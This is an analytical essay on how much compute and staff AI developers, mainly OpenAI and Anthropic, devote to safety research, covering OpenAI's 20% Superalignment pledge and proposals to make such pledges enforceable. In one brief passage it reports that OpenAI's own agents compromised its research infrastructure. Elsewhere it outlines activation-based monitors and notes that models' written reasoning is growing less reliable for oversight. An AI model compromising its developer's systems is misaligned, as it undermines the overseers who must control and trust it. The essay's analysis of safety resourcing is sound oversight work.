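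According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a leading model. This is reasonable, since a researcher who spends three months designing a test for deception might run it in an afternoon. The 6% figure is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes safety, and it can't show whether the safety researchers had enough compute. A better measure would be the share of their requested compute that managers turned down.

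Safety work used about 12% of the compute in research that AI agents led. If agent-led research had used a quarter of all research compute (an invented figure), the safety share of the rest would have been only 4%. One possible explanation for the difference is that the largest training runs are mostly capability work directed by humans, while agents run many smaller experiments.

Anthropic says it would expect these numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing AI development. This suggests that competition influences the current division, and that Anthropic is at least partly among the developers that are under pressure rather than unable to change. The company has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company, which would make it easier to see whether the shares respond to a change in circumstances.

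### OpenAI's turn to ChatGPT

In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude had become much better at writing code. ChatGPT had about 800 million users. OpenAI also had to persuade investors that its revenue would justify a valuation of $500bn.

The shift had started before the code red. Over the previous year, according to one person The Irish Times cites, OpenAI had wound down projects unrelated to language models. The teams behind its video generator, Sora, and its image generator, DALL-E, felt neglected and short of resources because leaders saw their work as less relevant to ChatGPT. The company reorganised teams around ChatGPT. One former senior employee said that leaders were in theory willing to support other research, but that getting resources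 for it was so difficult that "you always felt like a second-class citizen".

OpenAI then gave up video generation. Its president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company didn't have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems. OpenAI had built its Sora video models very differently from its main GPT series of language models, and Brockman thought it was very hard to sustain both with limited compute. Some research on Sora continued for use in robotics.

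OpenAI kept image generation, which was popular with ChatGPT's users. Brockman said this was possible because image generation now ran on the GPT architecture. Work on GPT therefore also helped image generation, while Sora needed its own development. This is the complementarity that Sydow and colleagues describe. Projects that share the main technology take fewer resources to keep, and each one that OpenAI keeps gives it another reason to improve that technology.

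Jerry Tworek's case is the best evidence that this made other directions harder to pursue. Tworek led OpenAI's work on reasoning models and wanted to study continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. People close to him said that leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI.

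But Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought the existing architecture was more promising. If he was right, OpenAI lost little by refusing. An outsider can't tell whether the company was locked into language models or had judged them better. Brockman clearly believed it had judged them better, and he told Kantrowitz that text models would lead all the way to artificial general intelligence.

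Two other senior departures had less to do with compute. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, joined Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham left in 2025 and suggested that OpenAI was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

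Chen rejected the employees' description. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both accounts could be true. If OpenAI divides its compute roughly as Anthropic does, most of it goes to research of some kind, but the video team could still have too little. Chen might also count a project to improve reasoning in the next GPT model as foundational research, while someone on the Sora team might call it ChatGPT work. His statement does not show how much compute went to ideas outside language models, which was the employees' complaint.

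The case shows that a large developer can change direction quickly when its leaders want to. Within about a year, OpenAI closed projects, reorganised teams and dropped a well-known product, and its long-term contracts do not seem to have hindered this. However, the employees who described refusals and closures did not say how much compute was involved.

OpenAI was also moving towards its largest business. The staff who gained already had the most users, the most developed tools and the support of the executives who granted credits. A shift of the same size away from ChatGPT would face opposition from those staff and executives, and would cost revenue. One former employee said OpenAI had "less of a luxury to slow down" because competitors could then pull ahead. Jenny Xiao, an investor who used to do research at OpenAI, thinks the company's advantage lies more in its users' habits than in having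 the best model. If she is right, OpenAI had more room to support other work than its leaders believed.

### Moving compute from training to safety

OpenAI has since moved 5 to 10% of compute from training new models to safety work, Chen told MIT Technology Review in September 2026.

The size of this shift depends on which compute the percentage refers to. If it refers to all of OpenAI's compute, 5 to 10 of every 100 chips were reassigned. If it refers only to the compute that had been training new models, and that training used half of all chips, only 2.5 to 5 of every 100 were reassigned. On the first reading, OpenAI moved a larger share of its compute to safety than the roughly 4% that Anthropic's safety work seems to receive in total. But Chen was describing a change in the share, while Anthropic measured its level, and the two companies may define safety work differently.

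Monitoring could account for much of the difference. OpenAI now requires AI systems to monitor its more capable models during reinforcement learning and tool-use tests, and to monitor Astra whenever it runs. Detectors that need little compute examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this adds about 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference, not to OpenAI's total compute. If 30 of every 100 chips were running monitored inference, the monitors would need another 6.

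Six chips in every 100 is already within Chen's range. If his figure includes monitoring, a large part of the shift may go to routine operations rather than new research. Monitoring is valuable, and it grows automatically as the models are used more, so nobody has to apply for credits each time. But it would leave researchers with little more compute than before for finding out why models misbehave.

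The shift was probably fast. OpenAI tightened its rules on 20 July, after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and Chen made his statement in September. If one led to the other, the transfer took about two months at most. In the first two and a half weeks, while OpenAI had paused some of its training, the reinforcement-learning compute going to Astra-class models was sharply lower, and most of what remained was for testing safety and security improvements.

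A much larger shift might also be feasible. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. A developer would log the GPU-hours each job used (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), along with details such as the chip type, model and user. It would then adjust for how powerful each chip is, classify the jobs and publish the totals.

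Most of the freed compute in such a plan could be used to earn money. Brockman has said there will not be enough compute in the world to satisfy demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's willingness to pay high prices for extra capacity in the third quarter of 2026 supports his claim. A developer that sold the compute it now uses for research might even be more profitable for a while. But if competitors kept training, it would later lose customers to better models, which is why Dean and Larsen want a method that lets companies check on each other.

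Dean and Larsen accept that a company under pressure could cheat their basic method, but they argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the method would be precise enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but not to confirm the kind of shift Chen described or to tell whether a developer gives safety research 4% of its compute or none.

### Changing the shares through growth

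A developer whose compute is growing can raise the share that goes to safety by assigning new chips to it. This is politically the easiest way to find compute for safety, because no existing project loses any.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 6 of them for safety. It decides to give safety 20% of all new capacity. When the total doubles to 200, safety gets 20 of the 100 new units and has 26 altogether, or 13% of the total. The next doubling adds 200 units, of which safety gets 40.

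| Total compute | Safety | Everything else | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 94 | 6% |
| 200 | 26 | 174 | 13% |
| 400 | 66 | 334 | 16.5% |
| 800 | 146 | 654 | 18.25% |

If the total has grown *G*-fold, the safety share is 20% − 14%/*G*. This approaches 20% but never reaches it, because the original 100 units are still divided as before. To reach 20% after a single doubling, safety would need 34% of the new capacity.

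This could happen quickly at recent growth rates. Anthropic's spending on compute grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, almost two doublings in a year. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, but a developer growing at that pace could go from 6% to about 16% in a year. Anthropic's shares changed in this way over that period, but the gains went to training, research and internal use as a whole.

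The method works badly when growth slows. If total compute grows by only 25%, the safety share in the example rises from 6% to 8.8%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Their compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they hold most of it, their compute can grow only about as fast as manufacturers can make chips. Epoch AI also notes that keeping up the recent pace requires exponentially rising amounts of capital, so money may run short too.

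New capacity may also be committed to serving customers before it arrives, if the developer borrowed money that it expects to repay from future sales. If half of every new batch has to serve customers, giving safety 20% of the batch takes 40% of what remains. Capability researchers would keep all their existing compute but get far less new compute than they had planned on, and they would probably see that as a cut.

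After two doublings, safety researchers would have 11 times as much compute as they started with. Agents that run experiments might use some of it, but a team that had not grown would struggle to find good uses for the rest.

Growth also doesn't slow capability research. In the example, compute for everything other than safety grows from 94 units to 334, about 3.6 times as much, even as the safety share improves. Whether the extra safety research counts as progress depends on why the developer wanted it. If the developer needs a fixed amount of work, such as a set of tests for one dangerous ability, the absolute increase matters, and growth provides it. But if more powerful models require more safety work, the increase may only keep pace with the added risk, or fall behind it.

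Growth in compute is also too slow to help in an emergency. A developer that discovers dangerous behaviour in a model cannot wait for the next data centre, so it has to take chips from existing projects.

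## Promises to reserve compute for safety

A developer that expects to come under pressure can decide in advance how much compute safety research will get, and arrange to face a penalty if it changes its mind. Economists call this a commitment device. One example is a savings account that charges a fee for early withdrawal.

Suppose a developer's managers expect in January that a block of chips will be worth $12m to the company in April if safety researchers use it, and $10m if the product team does. They plan to give it to the safety researchers. By April a launch is two weeks away and a competitor has just released a better model, so the managers now value the product team's use at $15m and give it the chips. A promise made in January would change this decision only if breaking it cost the company more than the $3m difference. Bad publicity might cost the company $20m in lost trust, but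 if outsiders have only a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the expected cost is $2m and the managers still break the promise.

The estimate the managers make in January isn't always better than the one they make in April. They may have learned something in between, in which case keeping the promise would be a mistake. The promise is useful when they can predict that the pressure of a launch will distort their judgement.

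Someone also has to be able to tell whether the developer has kept its word. For a share of compute, that means settling at least these points in advance:

- what the percentage is a percentage of, such as today's chips, all future chips or only those used for research
- when the compute will arrive
- which team or kind of work receives it
- who can overrule the promise, and on what grounds
- who checks, and which records they can see

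OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for security, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because the company set this rule in advance, nobody has to argue for a pause while an important training run is going well.

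### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

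The research plan depended on that compute. Leike and Sutskever wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at the job as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. They also planned to train misaligned models deliberately, to test whether their methods would detect them. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike wrote on Twitter, "20% of compute is not a small amount".

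OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute could have meant quite a small amount, depending on how the company interpreted it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said the company never gave the safety team clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The source thought it could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

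Suppose, for example, that OpenAI had 100 chips in the first year and tripled its total every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700. Tripling is an assumption, but Anthropic's spending on compute recently grew even faster. Over the four years, OpenAI would have 4,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year).

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
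|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 20% |
| 20 of the original 100 chips, throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| 20 chip-years in total, in equal parts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 20 chip-years in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.5% |

Safety researchers get 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. The phrase "secured to date" seems to rule out the top row, although "secured" might include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had already signed for another 200 chips, the base would be 300, and the second row would rise to 60 chips once the new chips arrived.

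The second row probably shows the most natural reading of the promise. Under that reading, the researchers would have had 20% of OpenAI's compute in the first year and 0.7% in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full and been giving the problem a tiny part of its resources by the fourth year.

### Refused requests and resignations

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 stock of compute. It got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute to start new projects between budget meetings, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when its requests were rejected, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped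 make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The promise covered four years, but the budget was set quarterly, and apparently nobody had written the promise into it. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after this, while another said they had existed from the start. The sources also said Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for its allocation. The allocation would have depended much less on his influence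 if the promise had been binding.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. According to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, Leike also complained that the team had too little say over the company's work. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the Superalignment team after less than a year and moving them to other jobs.

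### OpenAI's later account of the promise

That summer five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute was going to safety research (Senator Brian Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company would continue to uphold it (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024). He added that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company, not just one team. Altman posted the same message (NDTV, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*). Neither his post nor the letter's passage on compute included a figure for how much safety researchers had received.

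The 2023 announcement partly supports this account. Leike and Sutskever called their team the company's "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. However, they promised the compute for one problem, the alignment of superintelligent AI, and described making current models such as ChatGPT safer as separate, additional work. In its letter, OpenAI widened the purpose to AI safety in general and replaced the four years with "a multi-year period".

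Suppose a developer uses 3% of its chips to study how to align superintelligent systems, and another 17% to teach its current products to refuse dangerous requests, to test them before release and to look for misuse. Under the 2024 wording, it has kept its promise without reallocating any chips, because the full 20% counts rather than only the 3% that counted under the 2023 wording.

Even a developer acting in good faith will find it hard to separate safety research from other work. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and was essential to the first AI assistants. A developer could honestly count the compute used for it as safety research, product development or both. Anthropic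 counts work evenly balanced between safety and capabilities as capability research, which at least prevents it from overstating its safety research by including such work.

### The reported figure of 1 to 2%

According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the Superalignment team had received only about 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI objected that much of the article revisited earlier reports using anonymous claims.

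The figure agrees with what Kahn's sources said two years earlier, though some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. As a share of the 2023 stock, 1 to 2% is far below the 20 chips a year in the second row of the table and well below the 5 chips a year in the third. But it fits the last row, in which OpenAI provides 1 chip a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. On that reading, OpenAI was on schedule when it closed the team and has until July 2027 to provide the rest. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this in 2023, but the sentence allows it.

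The age of the hardware makes the shortfall worse. If an old chip does a third as much work as a new one, a team with 2% of the chips, all old, has less than 1% of the computing power. But the New Yorker's figure covers only one team, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI was keeping the wider promise that Kwon and Altman described.

No comparable figure for OpenAI's current share is public. In August 2026 the company wrote that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but it gave no percentage. Monitoring adds 20% to the inference it covers, a figure unrelated to the pledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute is monitored. Mark Chen said that OpenAI moved 5 to 10% of compute to safety in 2026, but this is a change, and nobody outside the company knows the starting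 level.

### Safety teams after Superalignment

OpenAI has kept reorganizing its safety staff, which makes a promise to them harder to track. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had worked on the long-term safety of highly capable AI at the company and that about 16 remained by August 2024. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects, so some of Superalignment's research continued after the team ended.

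OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Within weeks its safety staff were reporting to Chen, the chief research officer, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relied on reporting by The Information.

In July Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues he was leaving. OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Chen said he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the change as part of a long series of departures and team closures.

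The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risks and cyberattacks. OpenAI says that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

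For compute, the change in reporting lines probably matters more than the name. Chen can give safety more chips without negotiating with another department because it is in his part of the company, which may have made the 2026 shift easier. But he can also take the compute back, and there may be no executive of equal rank whose job is to object.

Frequent reorganisation also weakens any promise of compute to a specific team. If the team is dissolved, nobody has clear standing to ask for its compute, and outsiders comparing one year with the next have to guess where its work went.

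### Why OpenAI refused

OpenAI seems to have been able to give the Superalignment team more compute. The pledge concerned chips that the company had already secured, so keeping it did not depend on getting new ones. Executives revised the budget every quarter and could grant extra capacity between meetings. A team of twenty-five might have struggled to make good use of a fifth of OpenAI's chips, which would explain a slow start but not why executives turned down specific requests when the team was nowhere near its limit.

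Competition is a more plausible reason. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of much larger companies. Pachocki, who took over from Sutskever as chief scientist, recalls that the company sought far more compute than it had first planned and increasingly focused on a few directions that improved with scale. It believed this was the only way to remain at the frontier.

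This kind of pressure could explain why executives would not give up 20 chips in every 100. It does not explain well why they refused to go from 2 to 5, which would have satisfied the equal-parts reading. That increase would have taken 3% of OpenAI's compute from other teams in the first year of the example and 1% in the second. OpenAI accepted much more disruption in August 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it said greatly hurt its research. Its leaders were evidently willing to fall behind a little when they thought the danger was immediate.

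The remaining explanation is that OpenAI's leaders were unwilling to provide the compute, and there is some direct evidence for it. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman published a view of safety that, in Kahn's description, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to controlling future ones. Executives who believed this would have given Superalignment few chips even without competitors. Reports that the team's access to compute got worse after the boardroom dispute also suggest a cause inside the company.

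Competition presumably still made executives value other uses of the chips more. But on the available evidence, they refused mainly because they ranked the team's work lower than the public promise implied.

### Making a promise enforceable

An earlier commitment constrains a developer far more when someone else can enforce it. If Anthropic stops paying Amazon, Amazon can sue for what Anthropic owes under its $110bn minimum. OpenAI made its pledge to nobody in particular, so when its executives refused to provide chips, the safety team could only complain or leave, and Leike did both.

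A developer could give some of the same force to a promise it makes to its own researchers. It could state the amount in GPU-hours, adjusted for the power of each chip so that old hardware counts for less. It could set that amount aside in every quarterly budget before other teams make their requests, and require a board vote to reduce it. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could hold such a vote. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and it oversees safety practices across the whole business.

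A fixed reserve can be wasteful. Safety researchers with a guaranteed fifth of the chips might run experiments of little value just to use them, and some of the best safety work needs hardly any compute. Lending unused hours to other teams would reduce the waste, but the researchers would need to be able to reclaim them at short notice. Otherwise the borrowers would build projects that depend on the chips, and the reserve would no longer be available in practice.

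The weakest part of OpenAI's existing promise is outside checking. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards*, an independent analysis of the company's published commitments, notes that OpenAI has not said how it measures the 20% or what verification exists. The checks need not be very precise, and the compute logs that Dean and Larsen propose should be accurate enough to tell 20% from 2%.

OpenAI has begun to give independent assessors access to the company. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo learned from employees, Apollo can publish that it declined. An auditor checking whether a developer had reserved the compute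 it promised for safety would need similar rights of access and publication.

These first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, though, not on how OpenAI divides its chips. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that they also fall short of an earlier promise. Altman pledged on 12 September to give evaluators the same access as employees, but two months later the company offered them access that depends on what each evaluation needs.

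In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The current budget is a better base for a pledge than the 2023 stock of compute because it grows with the company. If half of the compute in the earlier example went to research, a third of that half would be 667 chip-years over four years, compared with 80 on the most natural reading of OpenAI's pledge.

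At Anthropic, a third of the compute for training, research and internal use would be about 22% of the total, more than five times what safety work seems to receive. Bengio and colleagues could not enforce their figure. It covers money as well as chips, so a developer could meet part of it by hiring. More recently, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares for safety.

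Pachocki instead wants outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce widely mandated safety standards, which developers would have to meet before they continue to build more capable models. The standards would require a result without setting the amount of compute used to reach it. A developer could not pass by relabelling product work as safety research, and if it needed 30% of its chips to produce the evidence, it would have to use that many.

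But judging whether a model is safe enough is much harder than counting GPU-hours. Pachocki himself reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, one of its main ways of checking them. A developer might also meet a weak standard while devoting very few resources to safety.

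## Moving researchers to different problems

A developer that assigns more chips to safety research also needs people who can use them. Chips work just as well on a new task if the software suits it, but researchers who change subject usually work more slowly, at least for a while.

Moving researchers to different problems is hard partly because they rely on tacit knowledge, which they can't fully write down. An engineer who has watched fifty pretraining runs can often tell whether a sudden jump in a model's errors will correct itself or requires stopping the run. That instinct is little help in designing a test for deception. Researchers also build their own tools and learn which colleagues to ask and whose results to trust. Newcomers to a subject also lack a reputation in it, so at a company like OpenAI, where executives decide which projects get compute, they may get fewer chips and less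 attention.

Researchers who move to a different problem keep many skills, including programming, statistics and the habit of distrusting a result that looks too good. The best evidence on how much they lose when they switch comes from academic science, because grants, papers and citations leave a public record.

### The price of changing a scientist's direction

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects. It also runs targeted competitions, each offering roughly $2m to $3m for work on a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study.

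Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, inferred how reluctant scientists are to change topics from which funding competitions they entered. If a scientist enters a competition close to her earlier work but ignores an equally generous one on a distant topic, the distance must have put her off more than the money attracted her. Myers combined many such decisions with the funds on offer and a measure of how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic. He also took into account that each applicant's chances depend on who else applies.

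Myers (2019) explains in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would have to expect to receive roughly $4m to change their research by 30%. A change of that size is common in the data, but $4m is much more than the NIH awards under any of its usual grants. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity to earlier work mattered more than money in scientists' decisions to apply. An earlier draft of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), measured the change differently and found that a "qualitatively small" shift would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1m a year. That implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year.

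These sums overstate what a company would have to pay, because a grant pays for equipment and assistants rather than adding to the scientist's income. At an invented exchange rate of $10 of grant money for $1 of salary, $4m in grants would be worth $400,000 in salary to her.

The estimate also can't distinguish scientists who are unable to change topics from those who are unwilling. A cancer biologist may not apply for money to work on opioid addiction because she would be bad at it, or because she cares about cancer. An employer would want to know which, since training can help with the first problem but probably not with the second.

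Myers then asked whether winning a targeted grant changes what scientists do. Winners and losers differ in many ways, so he looked for pairs of applicants whose results differed mostly by luck. He explains in an online appendix that peer review is organized by scientific subject, but applications compete for money within the institute responsible for a disease. Two proposals can therefore get the same score from the same reviewers, and one wins because its institute has more money that year.

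Applicants who won the NIH funding published more than those who lost, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. Scientists evidently can do the new work while they are funded for it, but most return to their earlier topics when the money runs out. A developer that wants a lasting move would have to keep paying for it, or keep the researcher on a team that normally works on the new subject.

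In the published paper, Myers writes that the extra cost of targeted funding may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. In the draft, Myers had found that the costs and benefits of targeted and untargeted funding were quite similar. So funders can pay a lot to get researchers to change direction and still get good results, if the researchers who accept are unusually able.

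He was surprised that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change what their laboratories study. Grants are for producing papers, and a scientist who spends a year learning a new subject has little to put in the next application. AI developers do pay for this, since a reassigned engineer earns the same salary while she is still reading other people's code as she does a year later.

### The pivot penalty

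Myers measured how reluctant scientists are to move, while Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured how well their work does after they move, in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025). Their data covered about 26 million papers and more than 1.7 million US patents. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with those the same author had cited in recent years, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap).

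A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Among the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of the most distant. The rate fell steadily in between, and patents showed the same pattern. The penalty for moving further from earlier work has grown over the past five decades. On these figures, it takes about 3.4 of the most distant papers to produce as many hits as one of the closest.

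The Covid pandemic was a test of what happens when scientists change topics to meet an urgent need. In 2020, researchers from many fields began studying the virus. Covid papers were cited far more than other work because so many readers needed the results. But among Covid papers, those whose authors had moved furthest from their earlier research were still cited less.

A developer's researchers can do more good as newcomers to an important problem than as specialists on a minor one, even though a specialist does better than a newcomer on the same problem. If a hit in a distant field is worth four times as much as a hit in the old one, 100 papers there produce the equivalent of 8.8 old-field hits, compared with 7.4 from 100 papers in the old field.

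If people move because their old work is going badly, weaker results afterwards would be poor evidence about the effect of moving. Hill and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing papers by the same author. They also looked at researchers who had to change course because a paper they had been building on was retracted. The penalty appeared in both comparisons too.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier draft thought that Hill and colleagues had under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the pivot penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure how far researchers had moved. Timing seems the most important of these to measure properly, because a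 researcher's third project in a new subject should go better than the first. Citations also depend partly on who knows the author, so a newcomer's paper may be as good as a specialist's and still find fewer readers. That would matter less inside a company where colleagues can run the code to see whether it works.

### When the terms of the job change

Researchers who don't want to move can leave, and a reorganisation can drive out people whose work it hardly affects. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, studied this in young Silicon Valley technology firms in the early 1990s. Their interviewers asked each founder what model of the organisation they had started with, and asked the current chief executive what the model was now. Baron and his colleagues sorted the answers by what attached people to the firm, how the firm controlled their work, and how it selected recruits.

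One common combination, called the star model, is to attract elite recruits with challenging work, select them for long-term potential and let them work independently. About 42% of founders in medical technology and research had this model in mind, compared with under 2% elsewhere. The model comes from academic science and seems much like the research side of an AI developer.

Usable data on turnover came from 101 firms, which lost an average of 13% of their staff a year. Turnover was higher where the chief executive's model differed from the founder's, and it rose with each of the three points that had changed. Baron and colleagues put the effect of changing all three at 3.9 percentage points, but that seems to be a slip. Their equation predicts the square root of turnover:

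√turnover = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of points changed)

They squared only the second term. Squaring the whole right-hand side gives a predicted turnover of 6.7% for a firm that changed nothing and 20.9% for a firm that changed everything, a gap of 14 percentage points. At those rates, 76% of employees would still be at the stable firm after four years, compared with 39% at the firm that changed everything. The coefficient falls from 0.660 to 0.523 in their fullest model, which accounts for the firm's age, size, funding, leadership and particular type of model.

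The extra departures appeared to be concentrated among the longest-serving employees, and higher turnover was followed by slower revenue growth. Giving up the star model was particularly disruptive. Among the firms that did so, predicted turnover was highest for those that switched to a bureaucratic model, though that result comes from a single company.

Baron and colleagues rightly call their findings suggestive. They couldn't date the changes, so some firms may have changed their model because people were already leaving. Founders were also describing intentions from several years earlier. A follow-up, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), compared changing the model with replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider. Changing the model did more damage, and a new leader alone did not significantly raise the failure rate, according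 to a summary by Stanford GSB (2007).

Giving a researcher a different problem doesn't change the model in this sense, because she can keep her independence, pay and colleagues. The move causes trouble when it breaks an understanding about why she was there. Some of the people who left OpenAI after it shifted its focus to ChatGPT described roughly this.

Whether a move towards safety work breaks that understanding depends on whom the developer hired. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Candidates who want the job have an incentive to say this, as thezvi points out. But if it is even partly true, Anthropic can move people towards safety work with less risk of losing them than a company that recruited on the promise of building the most powerful models.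 Anthropic would presumably have more trouble moving them away from it.

### Anthropic's reassignment

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was moving technical staff to safety and security. It had already moved dozens of people, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

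Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so 100 people are about 2% of the company. If "dozens" means 40, the two groups total 140 people, or 2.6%. Many employees work in sales, law or finance and could not have moved to this kind of work. If 1,500 employees could have (an invented figure), Anthropic reassigned about 9% of them. OpenAI's whole Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed.

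Taken literally, the pivot penalty would make 100 newcomers worth about 30 specialists. The real loss is probably much smaller, because most of these people are joining projects close to their old work, in alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. An engineer who built the software that serves Claude to customers already knows where a monitor could fit into it and how much the monitor would slow it down. Anthropic is also improving its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned, so someone from those teams may be editing the same files as before with a different aim.

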